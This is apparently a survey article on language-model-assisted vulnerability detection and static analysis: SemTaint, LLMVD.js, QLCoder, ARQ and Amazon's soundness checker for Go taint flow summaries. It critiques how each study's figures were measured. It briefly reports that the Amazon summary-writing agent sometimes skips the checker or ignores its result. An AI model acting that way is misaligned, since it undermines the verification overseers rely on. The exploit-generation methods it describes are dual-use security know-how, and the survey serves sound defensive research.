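SemTaint found 106 (65%) of 162 known vulnerabilities that CodeQL had missed. The researchers started with 957 vulnerabilities from npm advisories published up to June 2021. They removed 290 that CodeQL already detected, along with those that had incomplete records, fell outside CodeQL's vulnerability classes or were in very large packages. They used ten of the remaining 172, including the one in mrk.js, to tune the system and tested it on the other 162.

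CodeQL scores zero on this set because the set contains only vulnerabilities it missed, and SemTaint recovered 65% of them. A rough estimate of overall recall must also include the 290 vulnerabilities that CodeQL detected. Adding the 106 that SemTaint recovered here and the nine it found in the tuning set gives 405, which is 88% of the 462 vulnerabilities that CodeQL detected or the study used. If the 140 that the later filters removed all count as misses, overall recall is 67% of 602. CodeQL alone found 48% of those 602.

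These estimates assume that users keep CodeQL's specification and add SemTaint's. The test includes only vulnerabilities that CodeQL missed, so it can't measure what users would lose by replacing CodeQL's specification. IRIS had a loss of this kind on path traversals when GPT-4's sinks replaced CodeQL's.

Most of the gain came from better sources and sinks:

| What SemTaint had to supply | Vulnerabilities found |
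|---|---|
| Sources and sinks only | 81 |
| Call graph repairs, with or without new sources and sinks | 25 |
| Total | 106 |

Call graph repair accounts for about a quarter of the total. Four of those 25 appeared only after the researchers switched off CodeQL's sanitizer rules, which would probably add false alerts in normal use.

SemTaint raised no alerts for 27 of the 56 misses. For the other 29, it raised alerts, but reviewers decided that they didn't show the known vulnerability. Ghebremichael and colleagues don't trace the misses to particular causes or report how accurate each agent was, so it is unclear whether wrong sources, missing edges or mistaken sanitizer verdicts caused the most misses.

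### False alerts and cost

SemTaint's main test did not check for false alerts. Six of 30 alerts were false in a check of ten packages, but SemTaint had been tuned on those packages, and an alert counted as false only if it clearly showed no possible vulnerability.

A better indication comes from a search for new flaws in ten popular packages, where SemTaint raised 34 alerts. Thirteen were real, a precision of 38%, and corresponded to four previously unknown vulnerabilities, each in a different package and each confirmed with a working exploit. Ten of the 21 false alerts followed real paths on which the program properly sanitized the data. These arose because SemTaint, much like IRIS, leaves sanitizers in the package's own code to CodeQL. The other eleven flagged behavior that the package's developers intended.

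Model fees for the ten tuning packages, all fairly small, came to $92.75, or about $9 each. The paper gives no cost for the main test.

### Finding flaws without a specification

SemTaint's agents read much of the code that CodeQL will analyze before they finish writing a specification, which raises the question of whether they need CodeQL at all. Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026) tested this in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*. Their system, LLMVD.js, uses GPT-5-mini and no dedicated program analyzer. It works on packages for Node.js, the usual platform for running JavaScript outside the browser.

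One agent lists suspicious places in a package, and another discards those that an attacker couldn't exploit. A third works out what an attack would require, and a fourth writes and runs an exploit. An ordinary program then checks whether the exploit had a concrete effect, such as reading a marker file it shouldn't have been able to reach. Finally, the researchers inspected the successful exploits by hand.

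| Packages | Total | Flagged | Passed automatic check | Passed manual check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | 517 | 494 | 490 | 433 |
| Private collection of vulnerable packages | 259 | 257 | 256 | 244 |
| Recent npm releases | 260 | 112 | 84 | 36 |

On the public benchmarks, LLMVD.js confirmed 84% of the vulnerabilities. The best conventional tool that searched whole packages produced exploits for 111 of the 517, or 21%. Memorization probably doesn't explain much of this difference. When the researchers renamed variables and removed comments in a sample of packages, the number of valid exploits fell only from 108 to 107. The lost exploit was for lodash, where the agent ran out of steps while searching more than 1,000 files without meaningful names to guide it.

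Ni and colleagues also compared LLMVD.js with PoCGen, which combines a language model with paths from CodeQL. LLMVD.js produced valid exploits for 268 of 299 packages and PoCGen for 253, even though only PoCGen started from a published vulnerability report. The researchers think CodeQL's output added little because the model could infer the same flows from the code.

The recent releases were harder, and more than half of the exploits that passed the automatic check failed the manual one. Some ran internal code that an outside attacker couldn't call, and others replaced parts of the environment to make the attack work. In the two older collections, the most common fault was passing JavaScript's shared `Object.prototype` directly to the package, which an attacker normally can't do. Many of these are mistakes about sources, since the agent misjudged what an attacker controls, and it has to judge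 that correctly even without a specification.

*x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose rules address this problem. It contains 1,159 validated exploits for vulnerabilities in 965 Node.js packages, and the researchers plan to keep adding more. A language model writes many of the exploits, but program analysis decides whether to accept them. The analysis tracks the attacker's data from the package's public interface to a sink and rejects exploits that cause the harmful effect themselves. The researchers checked 100 accepted exploits by hand, and all were valid. However, the validator still depends on a specification that lists the sinks. In a sample of exploits for which it found no matching flow, one had failed because its sink was missing from the list.

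x.js shows how dated the test packages for SemTaint and LLMVD.js are, but not which system works better, because Afonso and colleagues didn't run any detection tools. The usual benchmarks stop in 2022, and SemTaint's data stops in June 2021. Counting each package once, the median vulnerable package grew from about 250 lines in 2021 and 2022 to 6,100 in 2026. LLMVD.js succeeded less often on larger packages, and SemTaint's test left out the largest ones, so both systems' main results are weak evidence of how they would perform on packages as large as those that advisories now tend to cover.

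Newer agents seem to handle larger programs well. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 40 JavaScript applications averaging about 37,000 lines, each with a vulnerability disclosed after the tested models were released. Claude Code with Opus 5.5, without web search, detected the known vulnerability in every unmodified application. This result measures recall on known flaws, not how many false reports a developer would have to read.

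Agent-only systems have had stronger results than SemTaint so far and cost less, though no study here runs both on the same packages. LLMVD.js averaged about 9 cents per package, roughly a hundredth of SemTaint's cost, but it used a cheaper model.

The best remaining argument for SemTaint's approach is that other CodeQL queries can reuse the repaired call edges without paying to run the model again. But SemTaint records sources, sinks and edges by line and column, whereas CodeQL's ordinary library entries name a package and a method. Adding a line near the top of a file would therefore stop SemTaint's entries for the code below it from matching.

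## QLCoder: testing a generated query on vulnerable and patched code

IRIS and SemTaint rely largely on hand-written CodeQL rules for sanitizers. In *QLCoder*, Claire Wang and the three IRIS researchers have a language model write a whole query, including its sources, sinks, sanitizers and any extra flow steps. The model starts from a published CVE and the patch that fixed it. The patch is also used to test the query, since a correct query should report the flaw in the vulnerable version of the program but not in the patched version.

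### One vulnerability through the loop

CVE-2025-27136 is a flaw in LocalS3, a storage server written in Java. To create a storage bucket, LocalS3 parses XML that the user sends. An XML document can contain a document type definition (DTD), which may tell the parser to load content from another address. An attacker can use this to make the server fetch internal resources and leak them. The relevant code, shortened, is in two files:

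```java
// LocalS3.java
XMLInputFactory input = new WstxInputFactory();
input.setProperty(XMLInputFactory.SUPPORT_DTD, false); // the patch
XmlMapper mapper = new XmlMapper(new XmlFactory(input));
services.register(XmlMapper.class, () -> mapper);

// CreateBucketController.java
XmlMapper mapper = services.getInstance(XmlMapper.class);
mapper.readValue(request.getBody(), BucketConfig.class);
```

The source is the request body and the sink is `readValue`. The patch changes only a parser setting in the other file, so the attacker's text still reaches the parser. To tell the two versions apart, a query needs a sanitizer rule for the `setProperty` call and extra flow steps that connect the parser's setup to its use.

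QLCoder runs on the coding agent Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4. The model gets at most ten attempts and can make up to 50 tool calls before each one. It can search a database of CodeQL documentation, sample queries and details of the patch, and it can use CodeQL's language server to complete names or find errors. A validator then runs the query on the vulnerable and patched versions and reports the number of matches, the patched methods that the query hit or missed, and suggestions for the next attempt.

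For LocalS3, an early query matched nothing in either version. The fifth attempt matched two places in the vulnerable version and none in the patched one, so QLCoder stopped. The run took 32 minutes and cost $2.18.

### The test as a formula

Let Q(vulnerable) and Q(patched) be the sets of paths that query Q reports in the two versions, and let Δ be the code that the patch changed. A query passes if all three conditions hold:

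```
1.  Q compiles and runs without errors
2.  ∃ π ∈ Q(vulnerable) :  π ∩ Δ ≠ ∅
3.  ∀ π ∈ Q(patched)    :  π ∩ Δ = ∅
```

At least one path in the vulnerable version must pass through the changed code, and no path in the patched version may do so.

This is enough to reject some bad queries. For AntiSamy, a library that removes dangerous content from HTML, the model wrote a query that treated `assertTrue`, a unit-test function, as a sanitizer. The query matched eight places in each version, including the repaired method, so it failed the third condition.

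A query could meet the third condition and still report 40 false paths elsewhere in the patched program. It could also pass by matching an incidental feature of the patch, such as the name of a new method, because the test uses only two versions of one program.

### 94 of 176

On an extended version of the IRIS benchmark, QLCoder produced a passing query for 94 of 176 CVEs (53.4%) in 111 Java projects. It did better on common classes of vulnerability, such as path traversal (31 of 48), than on classes with four or fewer examples (19 of 49). The average run took about an hour and cost $2.90.

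The paper compares QLCoder's 53.4% with 10% for Claude Code alone, but the 10% comes from only 20 of the CVEs, all from 2025. On those 20, QLCoder passed for 10 in one version of the paper and 11 in the conference version. On another set of 20, QLCoder passed for seven and Claude Code alone for two. QLCoder is clearly better in both comparisons, but the samples are small.

In the first comparison, Claude Code also received the validator's feedback, so the gap is mostly due to the database and the language server. Without these tools, its queries found the flaw in 11 of the 20 vulnerable versions, but nine of those 11 queries failed because they also flagged the patched code.

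### Why the F1 gap is misleading

The researchers also compared QLCoder with IRIS and CodeQL's own queries on 130 CVEs. They used F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). For a single CVE, recall is 1 if the tool finds the flaw and 0 if it doesn't.

| Tool | CVEs found (of 130) | Average precision | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLCoder | 104 | 67.2% | 0.70 |
| IRIS | 46 | 3.1% | 0.048 |
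| CodeQL | 26 | 5.5% | 0.073 |

QLCoder is given the flaw to look for and the place where the developers fixed it. It also revises each query against the same vulnerable and patched versions used to score that query. A general suite has to find flaws that nobody has described yet, in programs its authors have never seen. The table therefore shows that a query written for a known flaw can find that flaw precisely, but not that QLCoder would find more unknown flaws than CodeQL.

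The scoring widens the gap further because, as in the IRIS study, only paths through patched code count as correct. Suppose a general query reports 20 paths, of which one is the known flaw and four are real but unreported flaws. A quarter of its alerts are real, but its precision is 5% and its F1 is about 0.095. IRIS also ran out of memory on nine of the 24 CVEs from 2025 that it could handle, and the researchers scored those runs as zero.

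A fairer comparison would run QLCoder's queries on programs they weren't written for and count both the flaws they find and the false alerts they raise. The researchers report only that one query found two previously unknown bugs in two other repositories. They don't say how many repositories they searched or how many false alerts they had to read.

### Before and after the training cutoff

Claude Sonnet 4 may have seen the older vulnerabilities during training. To limit this problem, the researchers included 65 CVEs from 2025, since the model's training data ends in March of that year. QLCoder passed for 64 of the 111 older CVEs (57.7%) and 30 of the 65 newer ones (46.2%).

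The researchers call this consistent performance, but the samples are too small to confirm that. The true difference could be anywhere from roughly 4 points in favor of the newer CVEs to 27 points in favor of the older ones. The cutoff also doesn't divide the two groups cleanly, because the 2025 CVEs date from January to August.

The groups also contain different kinds of flaws. Path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection and command injection account for 104 of the 111 older CVEs but only 12 of the 65 newer ones. QLCoder passed for 59% of the CVEs in these four classes and 43% of the rest, so the different mix of classes could explain most of the drop even without memorization.

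Memorization is probably a smaller concern here than in a test of vulnerability detection, because QLCoder already gives the model the vulnerability's description and patch. The greater risk is that the query fits the patch too closely.

### Other instances of the same flaw

Three passing queries printed in the paper differ greatly in how far they would generalize.

The LocalS3 query is fairly general. It ignores the request and looks for any `WstxInputFactory` that reaches an XML parser without the safe setting. It could find the same mistake in other projects, but it would also flag programs that parse only trusted files. If a program declared the variable `input` as a `WstxInputFactory` instead of an `XMLInputFactory`, the query would probably still report the code after the same fix, because its sanitizer rule names only `XMLInputFactory`.

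The query for CVE-2025-0851, a path traversal in the machine-learning library DJL, starts out just as general. It tracks file names from Zip and Tar archives to the operations that create files. But its last lines restrict the results to methods called `untar` or `unzip` in classes called `TarUtils` or `ZipUtils`, so it would miss the same flaw in a class called `ArchiveHelper`.

The query for CVE-2025-27528, a flaw in the data platform Apache InLong, reports calls to a particular filtering method if the class lacks `filterSensitiveKeyByBracket`, the method that the patch added. It can check whether a copy of InLong has the patch, but it won't find the same flaw in another program. All three queries passed the same test, so the 53.4% doesn't measure how many of the 94 could find new flaws.

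Testing a checker on variants of the original program can show whether its rule is general or narrow. *Beyond Compilation Feedback* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a Linux patch that changed a loop's limit from `i < N` to `i < N - 1`. The loop also reads element `i + 1`, so the old limit let it read past the end of an array. An earlier system, KNighter, had generated a checker from the patch, but that checker looked for a protective `if` and ignored the loop's limit, so it flagged both the old and patched code. Yi and colleagues gave the model information from inside the analyzer, including a graph of the loop and its branches, and the revised checker compared the largest possible index with the size of the array. It correctly classified all 114 small variants with different names, sizes and loop conditions, while KNighter's checker correctly classified 56. The researchers chose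 this single example, but QLCoder's queries need a similar test.

Rules can also draw on more than one patch. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) groups related CVEs and discards patterns that don't generalize. Its rule for command injection in Python, for example, draws on 13 CVEs from different projects. Language model agents use the rules to decide which calls to inspect, so the rules are looser than CodeQL queries. The agents reported 2,933 findings in 14 programs, and the system obtained evidence for 644 of them by running the code. The rest aren't necessarily false, since the system couldn't run every target.

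*DNA* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes CodeQL queries to find variants of a known flaw. In 54 runs on 11 CVEs, only 44.4% of the queries compiled, and people still had to sort through the matches. A query based on a critical flaw in React's server components led to one previously unknown candidate, which the researchers reported and the project confirmed as technically valid.

### ARQ: refining queries on small programs

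In August 2026, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ARQ*, presented a system that improves existing CodeQL queries for C and C++. ARQ tests them on many small programs instead of two versions of a large one. One of its targets was CodeQL's query for double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice:

```c
if (a) free(p);
if (b) free(p);
```

If both conditions are true, the second line frees memory that the first already freed. CodeQL missed this because its query connected two `free` calls only if they were in the same branch.

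To find such gaps, a language model writes two nearly identical programs, one that it predicts the query will judge correctly and one that it predicts the query will get wrong. ARQ runs both with compiler-inserted checks for memory errors and similar faults. If the checks report a double free and CodeQL doesn't, ARQ has a confirmed miss. The model then revises the query, and ARQ accepts the revision only if it gives the right verdict on every program confirmed so far. ARQ alternates between misses and false alerts, which makes it harder for a revision to fix one by causing the other. But a clean run doesn't prove that a program is safe, because a different input might trigger an error.

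Wang and colleagues used three models to refine 12 official queries and tested the queries on two suites, Juliet and FormAI. Juliet is the collection of artificial programs that LATTE also used. FormAI consists of C programs written by language models and labeled by a tool that systematically explores each program's possible runs up to a fixed limit.

| Queries | Juliet: correct | Juliet: false | FormAI: correct | FormAI: false |
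|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CodeQL | 5,110 | 0 | 7,009 | 96 |
| Refined with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7,957 | 14 | 15,406 | 246 |
| Refined with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5,489 | 1 | 12,805 | 266 |
| Refined with GPT-5.4 | 4,946 | 15 | 12,457 | 195 |

The totals combine queries with very different results. GPT-5.4's gain on FormAI came almost entirely from one buffer overflow query, which went from 112 correct detections to 5,745. Gemini's revision of the use-after-free query found more flaws on FormAI but reduced correct detections on Juliet from 153 to none. ARQ had accepted this revision, so its own small programs didn't represent the cases in Juliet.

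Execution feedback made a big difference. When the researchers prevented the models from running CodeQL or the test programs, the revised queries found fewer flaws than the originals in five of six comparisons. GPT-5.4's queries made only 546 correct detections on Juliet. The models sometimes wrongly identified a weakness in a sound query and removed correct detections while trying to fix it.

Suites like these can show whether a query recognizes many forms of a known pattern and can expose regressions, but they are much less informative about false alerts in real software. The original CodeQL queries were already 100% precise on Juliet and 98.6% precise on FormAI, while about 77% of CodeQL's alerts were false in the test on current Java projects described earlier. The languages and queries differ, but the refined queries' 98% precision can't be assumed to hold for large programs. The suites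 also don't measure recall for each query, because their labels name broad classes of weakness and each query targets only part of a class.

In seven real C and C++ projects with about 985,000 lines of code, the refined queries found two candidate bugs that the originals had missed. The maintainers of the compression library zlib confirmed one. The other, in the image library libpng, is unconfirmed. Wang and colleagues don't report how many false alerts the refined queries raised on these projects.

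### Are imprecise sinks to blame?

In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (September 2026), Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee examined why CodeQL's hand-written Java queries raise false alerts. They reviewed 50 false alerts from each of the ten queries that raised the most.

| Main cause | False alerts (of 500) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed check or sanitizer | 183 | 36.6% |
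| Code outside an attacker's reach, such as tests | 147 | 29.4% |
| Misjudged trust, such as input from an administrator | 138 | 27.6% |
| Misjudged locking between threads | 25 | 5.0% |
| Imprecise sink | 7 | 1.4% |

Imprecise sinks caused almost none of these alerts. In the analytics system Apache Kylin, for instance, CodeQL correctly traced text from a request to the destination filename of a copy operation, but only administrators can make that request. In the database Apache Jena, text from a request determines which folder the program deletes, but the program first checks the name against a list of registered datasets.

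Model-written labels have been less precise. Even with GPT-5.4, wrong labels caused more than half of IRIS's false alerts. The two studies sorted alerts by different rules, so the comparison is rough. Still, if models labeled sinks as precisely as CodeQL's developers do, most of the causes in the table would remain.

The sample included 50 alerts from each query, regardless of how many the query had raised, so the shares don't describe a typical CodeQL report. For example, the query for untrusted text in log files produced about 60% of the ten queries' false alerts, but its alerts made up only 10% of the sample.

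A precise list of sinks may still be incomplete. CodeQL found only seven of the 81 known vulnerabilities that the selected queries could have covered. Sajadi and colleagues don't sort the misses by cause, so their study doesn't show how many were due to missing sinks.

The researchers then rewrote the queries to recognize the causes of false alerts they had found. The changes removed 409 of the 500 false alerts they had reviewed, but only 15.8% of the false paths and locations that the ten queries reported across all the projects. The changes also removed seven of the 56 paths that matched known vulnerabilities. Many of the new rules name particular methods that the researchers had reviewed, so people writing queries by hand ran into much the same problem as QLCoder.

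Finally, the researchers asked coding agents to remove 50 other false alerts by editing the queries. Claude Code and Codex with GPT-5.5 each removed only 14. They failed on the rest mostly because the majority of their queries didn't compile. With the researchers' rules as templates, Codex removed 28 and Claude Code removed 31.

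## Amazon's checker: proving flow summaries sound

QLCoder and ARQ test model-written queries on example programs, so they catch only the errors that those examples expose. Flow summaries allow a stronger check. A summary is a claim about what a piece of code can do, and an analyzer that has the code can sometimes prove the claim for every possible run. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, present a system at Amazon Web Services that does this for programs in the language Go. ("Taint flow models" is their name for flow summaries.)

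Amazon's checker extends Argot, the company's taint analyzer for Go. Most people run CodeQL to find flaws and accept that it will miss some, but Argot's users may want to prove that a certain flow can't happen, for example that passwords never reach a log file. One flow missing from a summary can invalidate such a proof, so the summaries have to be sound.

### Guess and check

An analyzer can compute a sound summary by tracing data through a function and everything the function calls. The work grows with the complexity of the code, even when the summary is simple. A function that decodes data and logs it might execute thousands of statements, but its summary is a single flow from the data to the logger. According to Kishor and colleagues, Argot can take minutes to compute that summary. A language model can guess it in seconds, and checking a guess often takes much less work than computing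 the answer.

In Amazon's system, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the summaries. It can read the source code, look up types, find out which variables may refer to the same memory, and run the checker on its drafts. It is prompted to include every possible flow, including flows through error values and modified arguments. The agent sometimes skips the checker or ignores its result, so the system always runs the checker at the end.

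The checker works by elimination. Let A be all conceivable flows from a function's inputs to its outputs, S the proposed summary, and R the flows that can really occur. The summary is sound if R ⊆ S. The checker doesn't know R, but it can list the flows that the summary leaves out:

```
M = A \ S
```

If the checker proves that none of the flows in M can occur, every real flow must be in S. It starts with three quick analyses:

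- **Types.** Go copies simple values such as numbers and strings when it passes them to a function. The function can't send anything back through such a parameter, so no data can flow to it.
- **Immutability.** If neither the function nor anything it calls ever writes to the memory behind an output, no data can flow to that output. The same goes for a return value that is always a constant.
- **Unread inputs.** If neither the function nor anything it calls ever reads the memory behind an input, no data can flow from it.

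If some flows remain, the checker traces data through the function's own body but not into the functions it calls. A solver deduces a summary for each called function. Together, these summaries must rule out the remaining flows in M, but they otherwise allow as many flows as possible because the checker must disprove each flow they exclude. The checker then applies the same procedure to each called function and its deduced summary.

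### ProcessReq, step by step

Kishor and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a function that parses a web request and logs it. In slightly simplified form:

```go
func ProcessReq(log *Logger, req *http.Request) error {
    // parseReq returns a string; its code is long and complicated
    body := parseReq(req)
    if body == "" {
        return errors.New("empty request")
    }
    logReq(log, body, req)
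    return nil
}

func logReq(log *Logger, body string, req *http.Request) {
    // record the host name and the parsed text
    go log.Write(req.Host + body)
}
```

Both parameters of `ProcessReq` are pointers, so the function could change the caller's logger or request, which makes each parameter an output as well as an input. There are four conceivable flows, not counting those from a parameter to itself: from `log` to `req`, from `req` to `log`, and from each of them to the return value, `ret`. The agent proposes a summary with only one flow, `req → log`, so the checker has to rule out the other three.

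| Function | Step | Flows still to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| `ProcessReq` | Start | `req ↛ ret`, `log ↛ req`, `log ↛ ret` |
| | Types | `req ↛ ret`, `log ↛ req`, `log ↛ ret` |
| | Immutability | `log ↛ req` |
| | Unread inputs | `log ↛ req` |
| `parseReq` | Start | None |
| `logReq` | Start | `log ↛ req`, `body ↛ req`, `req ↛ body` |
| | Types | `log ↛ req`, `body ↛ req` |
| | Immutability | None |

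The types analysis removes nothing at first, because `req` is a pointer and a return value always goes back to the caller. The immutability analysis removes the two flows to `ret`, which is always `nil` or an error with a fixed message. It can't remove `log ↛ req`, because it wrongly concludes that something inside `parseReq` writes to the request's memory. The third analysis doesn't help either, because the program reads the logger to write to it.

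The checker next handles the called functions. For `parseReq`, the solver deduces the summary `req → ret`. This is the only possible flow through that function, so the checker has nothing to prove. However complicated the parsing code is, `parseReq` can't copy data from the logger into the request because it never receives the logger.

For `logReq`, the solver deduces a summary with three flows: `req → log`, `body → log` and `log → body`. The last is impossible because `body` is a string, but allowing it is harmless and leaves less to prove. The checker must still rule out three other flows. The types analysis rules out `req → body`, also because `body` is a string. The immutability analysis rules out the other two because `logReq` and the functions it calls never write to the request's memory. That analysis failed on `ProcessReq` only because of the code in `parseReq`, which is no longer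 involved. The checker concludes that the summary for `ProcessReq` is sound.

The keyword `go` makes the logging run in parallel with the rest of the program. This would complicate an analysis that tracks the order of events, but the immutability analysis only checks whether any code writes to the request.

The checker catches missing flows but not spurious ones. If the agent had left out `req → log`, the checker would have had to prove that no data flows from the request to the logger, and the proof would have failed because that flow exists. If the agent had proposed all four flows, there would have been nothing to prove. That summary would be sound, but it could cause false alerts wherever a program uses the returned error.

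SemTaint, by Ghebremichael and colleagues, has no such proof, since another language model agent judges each summary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) gives some evidence of how this can go wrong. Its system, EVIDENT, sorts warnings about Linux kernel code. A language model writes a small C program that sets up the suspicious code, and program analysis then checks whether the reported error can be ruled out. The researchers tested it on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. The system missed real bugs when they gave the final decision back to the model or loosened the restrictions on the C programs. The restrictions matter because a badly chosen setup can make a real error look impossible. A wrong guess in Amazon's system can't hide an error this way, because the checker examines the function itself.

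### What the 93% counts

Kishor and colleagues tested the system on six Go codebases. They chose 97 methods that made ordinary taint analysis slow or unreliable, and the agent wrote a summary for each. Some were interface methods, which many types can implement differently. A summary for an interface method must hold for every implementation, so the 97 summaries covered 2,535 methods. The checker proved the summaries sound for 93% of these methods. For another 2% it found a proof but also found language features that could invalidate it, and for about 5% it found no proof.

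| Codebase | Methods | Proved | Proved with reservations | Not proved | Most general summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazon-ssm-agent (server management) | 1,952 | 91% | 2% | 6% | 1,800 |
| sample (encryption and file storage) | 551 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 547 |
| prometheus (monitoring) | 12 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| badger (database) | 11 | 36% | 64% | 0% | 6 |
| govatar (avatar images) | 6 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
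| ofxgo (financial data) | 3 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 1 |

Two of the six codebases supply 2,503 of the 2,535 methods, so the 93% reflects those two almost entirely. In the other four, the checker proved the summaries for about 23 of 32 methods without reservations and for the rest with reservations.

The last column of the table matters more because it counts the methods for which the checker had nothing to prove. For these 2,363 methods, 93% of the total, the agent proposed the most general summary, in which every input may reach every output. The checker had at least one flow to rule out in only the other 172. The 118 methods without a proof are presumably among those 172, in which case the checker succeeded on only 54 of them, or 31%.

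This 31% probably makes the agent look worse than it is. All 118 failures were in amazon-ssm-agent, and Kishor and colleagues trace them to a summary for an interface method with many implementations, so one bad guess can count as more than a hundred failures. They think the agent gave up on that summary because the task was so large, and suggest giving it only a few summaries at a time. But the successes are just as clustered, since one summary for an interface method can also add hundreds of methods to the 93%. It would be more informative to know what share of the 97 summaries the checker proved, but the paper doesn't report that.

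It is also unclear whether deducing summaries for called functions completed any proofs in the evaluation. 118 methods reached this step and 118 were left without a proof, all in amazon-ssm-agent. Kishor and colleagues call the step crucial for that codebase but don't say whether these are the same methods. If they are, the step completed no proofs in the evaluation, though it did complete the one for `ProcessReq`.

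The most general summary is often reasonable. For example, a method that turns an object into text has one input and one output, and data flows from one to the other. If the agent had used such summaries carelessly, they would have caused false alerts, so Kishor and colleagues wrote 16 rules of the kind "user input must never reach the logs" and compared Argot's alerts with and without the new summaries. They found no new false alerts. The test is fairly sensitive because they kept only rules that had produced no false alerts before, but 16 rules cover only a small part of how six programs might use these methods. They also warn that the flows Argot reported don't indicate real security problems.

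A summary can be correct even if the checker fails to prove it. The immutability analysis was mistaken about `parseReq`, and a similar mistake elsewhere could block the proof of a correct summary. The checker also rejects any function that uses global variables, because the summary format can't describe flows through them. Kishor and colleagues label all these cases "unsound". They set out to measure how often the checker rejects a correct summary but report no figure.

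The clearest benefit of the new summaries is speed. Without them, Argot failed to finish within 30 minutes on three of the six codebases. With them, checking and analysis together took about three minutes on amazon-ssm-agent, 17 seconds on ofxgo and three and a half minutes on prometheus. This let Kishor and colleagues settle nine rules that Argot couldn't before. The other three codebases gained little, and one of them, sample, took ten seconds longer. The agent took between 4 and 12 minutes per codebase to write the summaries. Kishor and colleagues also tried computing the summaries with ordinary taint analysis, which timed out on two codebases and produced sound summaries for fewer than 10% of the methods on the others.

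### What the proofs assume

The proofs hold only if the call graph is complete and the program has no data races, and the checker verifies neither condition. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one of them changes it.

Go's unsafe memory access and reflection can also undermine a proof. Unsafe memory access lets code reach memory that its parameters don't refer to. Reflection lets a program inspect and change its own values at run time in ways that are hard to predict from the code. The checker reports when code uses either feature, and the table labels these cases "proved with reservations". Kishor and colleagues inspected such cases in badger and ofxgo by hand and judged the summaries sound.

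Go's standard library uses both features heavily enough to cause problems, so the evaluation used the library summaries that come with Argot, on the assumption that they were sound. An omission in one of these summaries could invalidate the proof for any function that depends on it.

The checker also defines "flow" narrowly. `ProcessReq` returns an error only if the parsed body is empty, so its caller learns something about the request from the return value. The checker doesn't count this as a flow because no data moves from the request into the error. This definition suits command injection, where the attacker needs to get text into a command. It works less well for protecting secrets, because a program can leak a secret through a series of yes-or-no answers.

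The summary format can't describe functions that take other functions as arguments, and the checker also rejects such functions. This would be a serious limitation in JavaScript, where callbacks like the one in mrk.js are common. Kishor and colleagues suggest Java as a possible next language.

A proof also applies only to the program that the checker examined. For example, the checker might prove the agent's summary of an interface method for all 40 implementations. If a developer then adds a 41st that stores its argument in a shared object, the summary may no longer be sound. The checker therefore has to run again after every change. In the evaluation, a run took between 2 seconds and about 2 minutes 20 seconds. The language model has to write a new summary only if the old one fails the check.

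### When only the documentation is available

The checker needs a function's source code, but analyzers often need a summary because the source is unavailable. *DAINFER+* (Masoudian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) infers the behavior of Java library methods from their documentation instead.

DAInfer+ classifies each method by what it does to memory: read, write, insert or delete. For example, `Stack.pop` removes the top object and returns it, according to its documentation. DAInfer+ splits this description into two simple sentences and uses an embedding model to compare each one with a short description of each operation. The model turns text into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The sentence about removing the object scores 0.59 for "delete" and at most 0.31 for anything else. The other sentence describes a read, so `pop` both deletes and reads.

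Masoudian and colleagues compared several ways of finding data flows on 1,045 methods, which two researchers had labeled by reading the code and documentation. The figures for StubDroid, an older tool that computes summaries from compiled code, come from the same selection of classes.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DAInfer+ with embedding models (four tested) | 82–85% | 85–89% |
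| GPT-4o mini with examples in the prompt | 76% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder with examples in the prompt | 75% | 95% |
| StubDroid | 46% | 51% |

Masoudian and colleagues conclude that embedding models are better suited to this task than language models. The embedding models are faster, taking about five seconds at most for the whole set, while the language models took at least 15 minutes. But the language models date from 2024, so the accuracy results are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also filled in some missing descriptions by hand, for instance where a method's documentation contained only an instruction to use another method, so results on unedited documentation might be worse.

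At a recall of 84%, about one flow in six is missing, and nothing shows which ones. Amazon's checker could find the missing flows if it supported Java, but only for libraries whose code is available. For other libraries, the summaries can be only as accurate as the documentation, however good the language model is.

DAInfer+ also works out which methods can return an object that another method stored. For example, a program that puts an attacker's text into a `HashMap` with `put` can get it back by calling `get` with the same key. An analyzer without this fact stops tracking the text once it enters the map. DAInfer+ matches storing and retrieving methods by their operations, their types and the nouns in their names. On 60 classes, it found 88% of these relationships with 79% precision. ChatGPT, prompted directly with the documentation, found 11% with 14% precision.

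The relationships helped the taint analyzer FlowDroid find more flows in 23 Android apps. It found 225 flows without them, 304 with its own hand-written entries, and 310 with relationships inferred by an earlier version of DAInfer+ that used a language model. However, Masoudian and colleagues gave FlowDroid only the inferred relationships they had found to be correct, so the result, like LATTE's on routers, leaves out the effect of errors. They also didn't try to confirm that the flows were vulnerabilities, because this can depend on the developers' intent and the analyst's choice of sources and sinks.

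### Why source and sink labels have no such proof

The proof for `ProcessReq` shows that data from the request can reach the logger and nowhere else. It doesn't establish whether the request is untrusted or whether logging it is dangerous. These are judgments about threats, and they can change while the code stays the same.

*Inference for Ever-Changing Policy of Taint Analysis* (Chiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), another Amazon paper, gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in late 2021. Until then, analysts had treated logging calls as sinks for sensitive data, since a password shouldn't end up in a log. Log4Shell let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log specially written text, so the same calls also became sinks for untrusted data. A sound summary of a function that logs web requests would have been the same before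 and after the disclosure.

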